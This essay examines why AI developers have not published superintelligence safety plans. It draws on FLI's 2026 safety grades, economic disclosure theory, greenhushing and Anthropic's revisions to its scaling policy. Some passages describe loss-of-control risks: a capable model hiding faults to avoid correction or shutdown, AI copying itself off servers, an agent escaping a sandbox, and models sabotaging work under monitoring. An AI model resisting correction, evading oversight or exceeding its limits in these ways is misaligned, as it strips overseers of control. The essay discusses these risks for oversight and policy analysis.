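# Why AI developers do not publish safety plans for superintelligence

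## What a superintelligence safety plan is, and who has published one

Superintelligence is AI that exceeds the best human performance across nearly all intellectual work. No developer has announced such a system, but several companies are trying to build one, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google DeepMind and Meta. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, compares AI companies twice a year. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that many developers expect to reach superintelligence, or at least artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across the same range of work), within two to five years. In the first half of 2026, FLI looked for a published account of how each of nine leading developers would keep superintelligence safe and did not find one.

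People ask for a superintelligence safety plan because of the risk of loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct or shut down an AI system. Developers train models on examples and rewards instead of writing out their behavior line by line, so a model can end up pursuing something its developers did not intend, which researchers call misalignment. In a weak model this is a nuisance, because people notice the fault and retrain the model. A model more capable than its supervisors might be able to hide the fault, and might also have a reason to, since correction or shutdown would interfere with whatever it was pursuing.

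Meta's safety policy lists scenarios in which an AI acquires resources on its own or copies itself off the company's servers. It also includes a more gradual scenario, in which institutions rely on AI so heavily that people lose the skill to oversee it. Small failures of containment have already happened. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). That agent was not superintelligent, and it is still an open question what a company would do with a system that could outwit the people trying to stop it.

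### What counts as a plan

A superintelligence safety plan is a company's account of how it will keep superhuman AI under control, when it would stop, and who would govern the result. This definition follows the three parts FLI looks for when it assesses a company's "existential safety strategy."

A plan should first cover technical alignment and control. A company should have a detailed research agenda that is highly likely to solve the core problems in time. It should be able to show that it would detect a misaligned system and keep it under human control, and it should have decided in advance how to respond to serious warning signs.

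The next part covers the transition, when AI comes to match or exceed people in critical fields. Here FLI wants clear criteria for halting development or deployment. It also wants a concrete roadmap for having cyber-defenses ready before a dangerous system exists, so that terrorists or a well-resourced state cannot steal or sabotage it.

Finally, a plan should cover governance after a superintelligent system is built. It should identify who will direct the system and how the rest of society can constrain them. FLI asks for protocols to prevent a company's insiders from using the system to seize political power. It also asks how the company would distribute the benefits if AI replaced human workers on a large scale.

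This bar is high, and arguably too high in one respect. Nobody knows how to align a superintelligent system, so requiring an agenda that is "highly likely" to succeed comes close to requiring the solution itself. But the lack of a solution does not by itself explain why companies lack plans. A company could still write an honest plan that admits which problems it cannot yet solve, names the capability level at which it will stop until it has solved them, and names the people who will decide whether it has. That plan would probably fall short of FLI's technical standard, but it would answer all three questions and give outsiders something to check the company against.

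FLI also looked for numerical bounds on the chance that alignment or control fails, and found none at any of the nine companies.

### Documents that resemble a plan

AI companies publish a great deal about safety, and much of the disagreement over whether they have plans for superintelligence comes from documents that cover some of what such a plan would cover.

The closest thing to a superintelligence safety plan that developers publish is a safety framework, a policy that ties tests for dangerous abilities in upcoming models to safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, is typical. OpenAI tests each new model for certain abilities, such as help with cyberattacks, and sorts the results into levels. If a model reaches "High" for cyber ability, OpenAI must put safeguards against misalignment in place before using it at large scale internally. If a model reaches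 "Critical", OpenAI commits to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI can therefore wait until it has one of the most dangerous systems to work out the safeguards, whereas a superintelligence safety plan would set them out in advance. Frameworks also contain little about who governs the resulting AI. California now requires large developers to have a framework, and several companies have loosened the promises to pause in earlier versions of theirs.

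A research agenda describes the problems a company's scientists mean to work on and the methods they favor. The most substantial example is Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025), which is a borderline case. DeepMind's safety team addresses civilization-scale harm from AI that performs at about the 99th percentile of skilled adults. The team divides the danger into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks (harms that arise from the interplay of many actors, none of them solely at fault), and concentrates on the first two. Against misuse, it proposes to identify dangerous abilities early and restrict who can use them, with security and monitoring around the model. Against misalignment, it proposes training and other measures to make the model itself better behaved, plus security around the model in case the training has failed.

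The common element is the safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a particular deployment is acceptable. According to FLI, developers can show either that the model is unable to do the harm (an inability case) or that their safeguards would catch it if it misbehaved (a control case). An inability case is hard to make for a superintelligence, which by definition can do nearly everything better than people. Developers would therefore have to rely mostly on a control case, which requires people and weaker AI systems to be able to catch a stronger system misbehaving.

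The paper offers more of an answer to the technical question than most developers have, but it is still not a company's plan. It addresses a level of ability well short of superintelligence, and it leaves structural risks, which raise many of the governance questions, to others. FLI also separates strategies that a company's leaders have declared from proposals by its researchers, and a paper by the safety team does not commit Google to anything.

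A model's test report is easier to distinguish from a safety plan, because it covers a finished model rather than models that do not exist yet. When FLI asked Google about the state of its safety framework, Google cited the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro as a description of the tests on its latest release. Such a card describes what testers looked for in that model, but not what Google would do with a far more capable successor.

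Other publications are essays about the future. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) imagines widespread flourishing but warns that it is not guaranteed. Such essays can be sincere and can even shape a company's internal policy, but they express hopes, which outsiders cannot use to judge whether the company has kept its word.

Companies also write proposals for governments. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* covers independent evaluation of advanced models, government authority to block dangerous deployments, and help for workers whom AI displaces. FLI's assessment excludes documents that mainly advise others. That seems right for this purpose, although companies lose some credit as a result, because parts of the problem, such as coordinating a halt, are beyond any one firm. A company can fairly say that it needs a government's help, but it should still explain what it will do if that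 help does not come.

Outsiders have written about all of this at length and in detail. Larsen, Dean, Halstead and colleagues' *AI 2040*, from the AI Futures Project, describes a path on which humanity delays superintelligence until 2040 and makes all AI research public. Its supplements cover verification, security, how fast capabilities may grow, and alignment research. But it is a plan for the United States, China and the rest of the world, and no single developer could carry it out.

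### Four positions a company can be in

A company may have no plan, an unpublished plan, a partly published plan, or a fully published one. Outsiders cannot tell the first two cases apart, but they need different explanations. Fear of lawsuits could explain why a company keeps its plan private. It explains much less well why a company never wrote one, unless the company also fears that a court might later demand its internal documents.

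The best evidence on which companies have a plan, and which have published one, comes from a survey that FLI sent them in April 2026. One question was whether the company had a plan for keeping the AGI it was building controllable, safe and beneficial. The choices ranged from "No" through "Yes, internally" to a plan the company had shared publicly.

The Chinese developer Z.ai ticked "Yes, internally", which makes it the clearest example of a plan that exists but is unpublished. It explained that the field was developing fast and that "there are still many uncertainties surrounding the relevant solutions". Half a year earlier, in the Winter 2025 edition, FLI had recorded Z.ai as having no explicit strategy but actively developing one. Taken at face value, the answers seem to show that Z.ai completed a strategy within a few months, but there is no way to check. Its answer could refer to a worked-out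 strategy or a few pages of notes, and the reason it gave reads more like a description of an unfinished plan than of a secret one.

Anthropic ticked the same box, but it entered only a link to its Frontier Compliance Framework, a document on its website, in the space for explaining why it had not published its plan. It is therefore unclear whether Anthropic meant that it has a separate internal plan.

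Other evidence suggests that Anthropic has published parts of a plan. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* is a public list of dated goals in security, safeguards, alignment and policy. Anthropic removes some material from the public version to protect intellectual property and avoid helping attackers. It shares the full version with all full-time employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in the company's governance. Some of the goals are unusually concrete. For example, by January 2027 the company aims to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and have AI search them for signs of sabotage by staff or by the models themselves.

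The weak spot is alignment. In October 2026 Anthropic retired its only public alignment goal, which was to keep its models in line with Claude's Constitution, its statement of the values and conduct it wants from them. Anthropic said it had met much of the goal and wanted more time to consider which alignment goals are most effective. It committed to publishing more of its thinking but set no date. On the same page, it calls it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, AI could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. The company is candid about the gap this leaves, but alignment is the part of a plan that matters most for loss of control.

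OpenAI and Meta both answered that they had publicly shared a plan. Meta cited its safety framework, and OpenAI cited a web page, *How we think about safety and alignment*, which is organized around five principles: embracing uncertainty, defense in depth, methods that scale, human control and community effort. FLI considered these documents but found no explicit strategy at OpenAI and no existential safety strategy at Meta.

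The dispute is partly over the word "plan". A generous reader could combine the five principles with the conditional halt in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and get something like a plan, but it would still lack governance. In *Governance of superintelligence*, a 2023 statement, OpenAI called for strong public oversight of the most powerful systems and for people around the world to decide democratically on the bounds, but admitted that it did not yet know how to design the mechanism. It is more accurate to say that OpenAI has published parts of a plan than to accept its own answer or to deny that it has anything.

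### The grades

For the Summer 2026 edition, FLI assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. It combined public documents with the survey, which five companies returned. Seven outside experts graded the companies against absolute standards. Each expert graded only the domains within their expertise and decided how to weight the indicators. FLI averaged the grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

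Existential safety was the weakest domain across the industry. The highest grade in the table is D+. (One line of the accompanying text puts the ceiling at C-, but no company in the table reaches it.)

| Company | Existential safety grade | What FLI found on strategy | Survey answer on having a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | D+ | No explicit strategy; regular updates to research and planning | Yes, internally |
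| OpenAI | D+ | No explicit strategy; regular updates to research and planning | Yes, publicly shared |
| Google DeepMind | D | No explicit strategy; regular updates to research and planning | None shown |
| Meta | F | No strategy; has started to engage with the topic | Yes, publicly shared |
| Z.ai | F | No public strategy; reports an internal one | Yes, internally |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | No public strategy | Did not return the survey |
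| xAI | F | No strategy; early efforts without follow-up | Did not return the survey |
| DeepSeek | F | No public strategy | Did not return the survey |
| Mistral | F | No public strategy | Did not return the survey |

On FLI's scale, a D means vague or incomplete plans with little technical rigor, and an F means no credible strategy. But the difference between a D+ and an F mostly reflects research and has little to do with whether a company has a plan. Strategy is one of four indicators in the domain, alongside monitoring of models inside the company, published safety research and support for outside researchers. FLI states that even Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had "no explicit safety strategy", and that they scored above the rest only because they had a stronger record of doing research and supporting other people's. FLI counted 46 relevant publications from Anthropic since 2023,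 40 from Google DeepMind and 28 from OpenAI, against nine from Meta, four from Alibaba Cloud and none from the remaining four companies.

FLI campaigns on the issue it is grading, which may affect how far its grades can be trusted. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several prominent members of the panel share its concerns. One of them, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, called the companies' lack of progress toward credible plans "scandalous" in a comment that FLI published with the results. FLI also scores companies on whether they endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and controllable, so a developer that disagrees with the call loses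 credit.

Mistral, the French developer at the bottom of the overall ranking, told Axios that the approach penalizes companies that release their models openly, since its customers can add the safety controls their own setting requires. This is a reasonable complaint about some of the indicators, but a weaker response to the question about superintelligence. A company cannot recall a model once anyone can download it, so a developer that planned to release a superhuman model openly would need an especially good explanation of why that was safe.

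The panel's leanings affect the grades more than the finding that plans are missing. Different experts might well have given Anthropic a C. But a company that had published a full plan could refute the finding by citing that plan. When FLI invited the companies to do so, OpenAI and Meta cited documents that anyone can read and judge.

The more serious limit is that FLI can grade only what companies disclose. It acknowledges that this makes poor transparency hard to distinguish from poor strategy, and that it has to assume official statements are truthful. An F for DeepSeek may mean that the company has given the matter no thought, or that it has but published nothing.

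### Statements since the index

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published statements that relate more closely to superintelligence safety plans than most of the material available to FLI.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. As Constantin describes the proposal, developers would agree on a series of capability thresholds and would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. OpenAI favors measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and would tie the first threshold to whether people can still monitor what models do.

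This proposal outlines a halting rule. The conditional halt already in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework depends on particular dangerous abilities, whereas the new limits would apply to a model's overall capability. OpenAI does not say what the first limit would be, who would check that developers respect it, or what would happen to a developer that did not. It says society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Because the proposal is for all developers together, it leaves open what OpenAI will do if the others decline.

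Anthropic's statement is an essay by its chief executive, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which sets out principles for legislation and the voluntary steps Anthropic has taken toward them. The company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve future AI, and this delay could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the company has put off the start of training for its next model until at least January 2027. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that it has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

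Because these are actions, they count for more than a promise. They are part of managing the transition. A company that has stopped once has shown that it can stop, but FLI also wants the criteria for stopping announced beforehand, so that outsiders can tell whether the company stopped when it should have. Some of this may come from Anthropic, which has set itself a deadline of January 15, 2027, to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development or explain why it decided against one. That framework would again be addressed to policymakers.

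Neither statement is a full plan, but both companies have published parts of one. FLI's evidence on the other seven ends on June 3, 2026, so it would not include any plan published later.

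## When a company gains by saying nothing

Economists have a standard argument that a company with an unpublished plan, as Z.ai says it has, should not be able to stay silent for long, because its audience will conclude that the plan is bad. They call this result unraveling. The argument is a useful baseline because most of the reasons a company might have for staying silent involve one of the argument's premises being false.

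### Why silence should not last

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) explains the idea with a seller of apples. The buyer knows that a box holds between zero and 100 apples, that the seller has counted them, and that he cannot lie but can say as little as he likes. If he says the box holds at least six apples, she should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so and received a better price. If he says nothing, she should assume the box is empty.

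Applied to safety plans, the argument has four premises:

- The company knows how good its plan is.
- Outsiders can check what it publishes, so it cannot pass off a bad plan as a good one.
- Publishing costs nothing.
- The audience knows all this and reads silence as bad news.

Suppose that the quality of plans runs from 0 to 100, with companies spread evenly along the scale, and that each company wants the audience to rate its plan as highly as possible. At first, only companies with plans of 80 or better publish. The remaining plans average 40, so the audience rates every silent company at 40. Every silent company with a plan above 40 can then raise its rating by publishing. Once they have all published, the average among the silent companies falls to 20, which gives those between 20 and 40 a reason to publish. The average then falls to 10, then to 5, and so on until only the worst company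 has nothing to gain. A company with a plan of 15 may be embarrassed by it, but it publishes because the audience would otherwise assume something worse.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who can conceal facts about his product but cannot misstate them. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behavior, the buyer adopts "extreme skepticism" toward anything the salesman leaves out, and the salesman's best response is to disclose everything. Grossman stresses that buyers can reason this way without any experience with the seller, by thinking only about his motives. That matters for superintelligence because nobody has yet been able to compare a company's plan with the outcome.

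If all four premises held, developers would have published plans by now, many of them mediocre. None of the nine developers FLI assessed has published a complete plan. Either at least one premise is false, or every company is at the bottom of the scale.

### Publishing has a cost

A disclosure cost is any harm a company suffers by publishing, such as legal exposure, criticism or help to rivals. Verrecchia added a fixed disclosure cost to the theory in 1983. Smith's Stanford lecture slides, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, present a simple version in which companies with plans above some cut-off publish and the rest stay silent.

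Call the cut-off t and the cost c. The silent companies have plans between 0 and t, so the audience rates them at the average, t/2. A company exactly at the cut-off does equally well either way. It gets t − c if it publishes and t/2 if it does not:

t − c = t/2, so t = 2c.

At a cost of 30, therefore, the 60% of companies with plans below 60 stay silent. At a cost of 50, every company does, because even one with a perfect plan would get only 50 by publishing, the same as it would get if all of them stayed silent. The cut-off rises twice as fast as the cost because each company that joins the silent group has a better plan than those already in it, which raises the group's average and makes silence more attractive to the next company.

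These numbers only illustrate the argument. Nobody has scored safety plans from 0 to 100 or measured on the same scale how much a company loses by publishing one.

The example shows why silence is harder to interpret when publishing is costly. If publishing is free, a silent company has the worst possible plan, but if it costs 30, the plan could be anything from worthless to fairly good. It is harder to explain why all nine developers have held back. If each company's plan were an independent draw from the even spread, the chance of all nine falling below 60 would be about 1%. This figure is only illustrative, because the companies draw on much of the same research and their plans are therefore not independent. Still, if cost alone explains why nobody has published a full plan, either the cost must be very high or most of the plans must be poor.

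Companies also share an interest in silence. Smith points out that disclosure does not change the average rating across all companies, so whatever they spend on it is a loss to them as a group. With a disclosure cost of 30, every company with a plan below 80 would be better off if nobody published and the audience rated them all at 50. Without an agreement, their silence would not last, because a company with a plan of 95 would get 65 by publishing instead of 50.

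A fixed cost is a simplification, and Smith notes that people often criticize the theory for it. For safety plans, the cost probably depends on the plan's quality and content. Critics will do the most damage to a weak plan, and rivals will learn the most from a strong one. A company with an alignment technique that works might therefore keep the details secret. But naming the people who can order a halt would reveal much less, so the wish to keep secrets from rivals does little to explain why the governance parts of plans are missing.

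### The audience does not know if there is a plan

Managers withhold some information even though disclosing it would give nothing away to rivals. Dye (1985) studied why in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, using forecasts of a firm's annual earnings as an example. In his model, investors cannot be sure that a manager has any information to disclose, and a manager who has none cannot prove it. A manager with bad news can therefore stay quiet and be mistaken for one who has no information.

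On the same scale from 0 to 100, suppose that publishing is free, but that half of all companies have nothing to publish yet and the audience rates those companies at 50, the average. Solving the equation in Smith's slides then gives a cut-off of about 41. Companies with plans below the cut-off stay silent, and the audience gives them more credit than they deserve.

Parts of this fit AI developers well. Smith suggests that Dye's model suits drug development, where clinical trial results arrive at unpredictable times. Results in alignment research are at least as hard to schedule. A developer may also be unsure how good its own plan is, which would fit the reason Z.ai gave for not publishing.

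Having no plan counts against a company that expects to build superintelligence within a few years, whereas Dye's uninformed manager is an average manager and is not judged worse for having no forecast. If the audience rated a company without a plan at 0, a company with even a poor plan would publish it to avoid being mistaken for one without. So Dye's explanation works only as long as people accept "not yet" as a reasonable answer, which should get harder as the technology gets closer.

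Dye's explanation also cannot explain why a company would keep a good plan private. Smith shows that the cut-off for publishing in this model is always below the average, however many companies have nothing to disclose. So a company with an above-average plan would publish it unless something else stopped it.

### Nobody can check the most important claims

Unraveling happens only when outsiders can easily verify a seller's claims, such as the weight of a diamond. Grossman contrasts this with a doctor who says he is the best ulcer doctor in the world. The patient cannot test that claim, and the doctor might need to give her four years of medical training to explain what he knows. When sellers cannot prove their quality or signal it some other way, buyers treat good and bad sellers alike.

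Outsiders could check some parts of a superintelligence safety plan, such as whether a company had named a decision-maker, set a threshold for halting or kept to a waiting period like the one Anthropic has promised. They could not check whether a monitoring method would work on a system more capable than any that exists. A company with an excellent method might publish much the same document as a company with a useless one, so it would get little credit for being better. This is a decent excuse for keeping quiet about the technical part of a plan, but not about the parts outsiders could check.

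Grossman suggests that sellers can get around the problem by offering a warranty. A carmaker who cannot prove that a car is well built can promise to pay if it breaks down, and buyers will be suspicious of a carmaker who offers less than full cover. A developer could similarly accept full liability for harm from loss of control. But a warranty works only if the seller can pay, and after a catastrophe the company might have far too little money, or nobody might be left to collect it.

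Milgrom also assumes that the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding information. Outsiders can see that a company has not published a halting rule, but they cannot tell whether it has one.

Milgrom considers a variation in which the buyer can take in only a limited number of facts. The salesman reports the most favorable ones, and the buyer assumes that every omitted fact is no better than the worst one reported. Readers of AI companies' safety documents are in a similar situation. They see a lot about research and testing and much less about who will govern the result. Milgrom's logic suggests that the missing parts are the weak ones. OpenAI's admission about public oversight and Anthropic's retired alignment goal are consistent with this.

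### Audiences often let silence pass

All of this assumes that the audience draws the right conclusion from silence. Suppose that publishing costs 10. If everyone is skeptical, the cut-off is 20. Now suppose that half the audience assumes any silent company has an average plan, worth 50, while the other half still rates silent companies at t/2. A silent company's overall rating is then 25 + t/4, and setting this equal to t − 10 gives a cut-off of about 47, so more than twice as many companies stay silent. Even if publishing were free, the cut-off would be about 33.

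*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports experimental evidence that people do behave this way. Participants played a laboratory game in which one player, the sender, saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it or stay silent, but could not lie. The other, the receiver, then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more for high ones. If unraveling worked perfectly, senders would reveal every number above 1, and receivers would treat silence as a 1.

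Senders revealed favorable numbers but withheld unfavorable ones, and many receivers were not skeptical enough about the numbers they did not see. Senders seem to have understood this. How much they withheld was closely related to what they expected receivers to do, and on average those expectations were accurate.

Jin and colleagues write that the receivers made their mistakes "in the absence of repeated feedback", so people may learn to distrust silence if they keep finding out what was being withheld. There is almost no such feedback for superintelligence plans, because the public will not find out whether a silent company had a good plan until the company publishes it or needs it.

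Studies of consumers have had similar results to the laboratory game with numbers, which is very different from a company's safety plan. Across the six experiments in *Mind The (Information) Gap*, consumers failed to distinguish information that marketers had left out on purpose from information that was missing for other reasons. When they noticed that a marketer was deliberately withholding something, they made generous guesses about it.

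Restaurants offer a test outside the laboratory. In 2011, Maricopa County in Arizona started giving restaurants hygiene grades from A to D and letting them choose whether to disclose their grades. This is close to the ideal case for unraveling, since an inspector has checked the grade and posting it costs almost nothing. *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin, Leslie and colleagues, 2018) found that only 58% of inspections led to a grade being posted online.

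Restaurants with worse results were generally less likely to disclose their grades. But among those with an A, the better ones disclosed less often than the weaker ones. Bederson and colleagues think the best restaurants were countersignaling, or staying silent to show that they did not need the grade, while weaker A restaurants and the better B restaurants disclosed theirs to stand out.

I don't expect confidence to explain much of a leading AI developer's silence. Countersignaling works when the audience already has other good evidence of quality, as diners do about a well-known restaurant, and there is no comparable evidence about anyone's ability to control superintelligence. The developers with the strongest safety research also publish more about their plans than the others do, whereas countersignaling would lead them to publish less.

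A company may also be unsure what its audience wants. *Silence is Safest* (Bond and Zeng, 2018) argues that this uncertainty can itself make silence the safest choice. A superintelligence safety plan has several audiences with conflicting preferences. A firm promise to stop training at a certain level might reassure a regulator but alarm an investor. A company that cannot predict which reaction will matter more can avoid both by promising nothing specific.

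### Companies that went quiet about climate targets

Some companies similarly keep quiet about their climate goals, a practice called greenhushing. In 2022 the climate consultancy South Pole surveyed 1,200 large companies with net-zero targets in 12 countries. Most had also set science-based targets, which are goals for cutting emissions in line with climate science, but 23% did not plan to publicize them (Insurance Journal, 2022). South Pole's *Going green, then going dark* warns that this silence makes corporate targets harder to scrutinize.

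The survey is useful evidence because the companies told the surveyors that they had targets. Outsiders who saw only the public record could have wrongly concluded that these companies had none. The survey is less informative about motives, which the study suggested rather than measured. According to Ecotextile News, it suggested that the companies were possibly worried about "media scrutiny, NGO critique and the threat of lawsuits".

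In a later survey of more than 1,400 companies, South Pole found that 81% thought communicating their net-zero goals was good for their bottom line. Many were going quiet about those goals anyway, though the survey's 58% figure covers only companies that found communicating as difficult as before or more so. South Pole sells climate consulting and develops carbon offsets, so it has a commercial interest in how companies talk about their climate goals.

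A more favorable interpretation is that some companies may have gone quiet because they could not support their climate claims, in which case the public lost little. The NewClimate Institute, a research group, argues that people should see the silence in the context of tighter rules against misleading environmental claims. In March 2024, the Science Based Targets initiative, which sets voluntary standards for corporate climate goals, removed unsubstantiated net-zero commitments by more than 200 companies.

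More recent evidence suggests that the retreat has been limited. Net-zero targets cover 64% of the listed companies in a tracking study, about the same as in 2025 (EHS Today, *Net Zero Commitments Continue*, 2026). Leading American companies have also kept publishing sustainability reports (Sustainability Online, *Top US companies maintain sustainability reporting despite regulatory and political shifts*, 2026). Only 8% of companies had reduced their environmental commitments, according to Realpe Iregui's *Solo 8% de empresas redujo compromisos ambientales pese al temor al ‘greenwashing’* (2026). The same article cites a 2025 survey by the communications firm Edelman, in which 53% of consumers took a brand's silence about its environmental initiatives as a sign of inaction. If that is roughly right, almost half of consumers do not penalize silence in the way the unraveling argument requires.

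The comparison with climate targets makes it more believable that an AI company could be hiding a safety plan to avoid criticism, but it does not make it likely that all of them are. Even in South Pole's 2022 survey, only a minority of companies meant to keep their targets quiet, and a climate target is much easier to write than a plan for controlling superintelligence.

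## Avoiding a standard to be held to

An AI developer might keep quiet about its safety plans to avoid criticism, as some companies have done with their climate targets. Outsiders can compare a specific plan with what the developer later does, and they may punish a developer that departs from its plan more harshly than one that never published one. A developer that expects this has a reason to publish nothing, or to publish a plan so vague that nobody can show the developer departed from it.

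This explanation is easier to test than most, because AI companies have been making and revising safety promises since 2023.

### Why a long plan is risky

Suppose a company publishes ten promises and has a 90% chance of keeping each one, independently of the others. The chance that it keeps all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so it will probably break at least one even though it is fairly reliable.

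Suppose a broken promise brings a company five times as much criticism as publishing nothing, and keeping every promise brings none. To minimize expected criticism, the company should publish only if the chance of breaking any promise is below 20%. If each promise has an independent 10% chance of being broken, the company could make two (a 19% chance of breaking at least one) but not three (27%). The fivefold figure is invented, but any penalty of this kind gives companies a reason to keep their plans short.

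Real safety frameworks are much longer. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how AI companies change their frameworks, traced 73 commitments in the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Even a company with a 99% chance of keeping each commitment would have only a 48% chance of keeping all 73.

A company's promises are correlated. If a rival pulls ahead, the company might shorten its testing, drop a planned pause and move staff off safety work all at once. Correlation raises the chance that the company keeps all ten promises, up to 90% if they are either all kept or all broken, but it also means that the whole plan may fail at once.

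Companies also have much more control over whether they keep some promises than others. A developer cannot be sure of solving an alignment problem by a given date, but it can name the people who would decide on a halt and be almost certain of keeping its word. The risk of breaking a promise is therefore a good reason to leave out technical deadlines, but a poor reason to leave out governance.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

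The RSP is the best test case, because Anthropic began with an unusually firm promise and later withdrew it. Anthropic published the first version in September 2023, when no other developer had a framework of this kind. The policy consisted of if-then commitments, which required stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL), described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail, and left the higher levels largely undefined.

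Anthropic committed, in bold type, to pause its scaling or delay new models whenever it could not meet the safety procedures for the level it was reaching. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organization GovAI, describes only a narrow exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe.

Many people took Anthropic's policy to mean that the company would stop building its tools if it believed they had outstripped its ability to control them. Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, explains the policy this way in the institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*.

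Anthropic's staff encouraged this reading. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger telling a critic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear" and accusing him of not having read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company. Hubinger has since said he meant only that Anthropic had stated clearly where its lines were, and that he had not claimed they would never move.

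Anthropic first changed its commitments in October 2024. In its version history, Anthropic (2026) lists four ways it had fallen short of the original policy, including finishing a round of tests three days late. It concluded that it needed more flexibility and extended the interval between tests from three months to six.

The same revision weakened the promise to pause. If Anthropic could not put ASL-3 safeguards in place immediately, it would now "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" until it could. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account of the revision. Anthropic also widened the exception so that it could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protections.

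Anthropic kept a narrower commitment to pause, still promising to stop training a model that needed ASL-3 security if that security was not ready. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the RSP as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, but it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers whom ASL-3 security had to stop. Anthropic made this change in May 2025, the same month it activated its ASL-3 safeguards.

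### What replaced the promise

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3 and removed the general promise to pause. Amodei and the board approved the rewrite unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, which summarizes a TIME article.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, so the results were weak evidence that the rest of the industry should act. The political climate had turned against regulation. And a single company might be unable to implement the higher levels of safeguards by itself. The research organization RAND, for example, says its top standard for protecting models from theft is "currently not possible" to meet.

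Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It commits to keeping safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3, whatever its competitors do. More demanding measures, such as security against theft by hostile states, have become recommendations. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start from a high level of protection, which it could lower if competitors failed to match it, but now starts from a lower level and will go higher only if others do too or if it has a clear lead.

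Anthropic replaced the pause with two kinds of document. The first is a Risk Report, published every three to six months, which assesses the danger from Anthropic's models, including some used only internally, and explains why the company decided to proceed. The second is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose targets Anthropic calls public goals rather than hard commitments. The company promises to grade its own progress toward them openly. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, describes the Roadmap as "subject to change", although Anthropic says it will try not to weaken a goal simply because it cannot meet it.

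Anthropic's one remaining promise to delay applies if it builds a model that can automate AI research and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. It would then delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

### Pressure on the people judging the risk

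Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, helped develop the idea of RSPs in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He is defending his own work, but his account is valuable because it describes from the inside how a company reacts to a standard it set for itself.

The next thresholds in the old policy implied protection against state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve that within about two years except by pausing or doing something nearly as drastic. Declaring that a model had crossed one of these thresholds could therefore have been extremely damaging to Anthropic. He describes "enormous" pressure to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities, or that safeguards were on track. He wanted to remove that pressure, though he does not think the company made any unreasonable calls.

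Two weeks before the rewrite, for example, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the first of its two thresholds for automating AI research. It admitted that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out with confidence and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Version 3 then replaced the two thresholds with a single one at the level of the higher. This does not show that Anthropic was wrong about Opus 4.6, and the company published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. But the judgment was close enough that the pressure could have affected it.

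Karnofsky still wants public goals, because he thinks people try hard to meet a goal if missing it would count against them in performance reviews, annoy their leaders and embarrass the company. The ASL-3 rules on misuse, for instance, pushed Anthropic to build filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, which required cooperation from many teams with other priorities. That target was ambitious but achievable, whereas the targets for the next level were so daunting and abstract that people no longer felt any urgency to meet them.

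Karnofsky writes that he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first responsible scaling policy (RSP) if he had known how people would react to later changes. This supports the idea that companies promise less when they expect others to hold them to it. He is also wary of committing to outside reviewers too early, partly because a company can do little if a credible reviewer criticizes it unreasonably based on confidential details.

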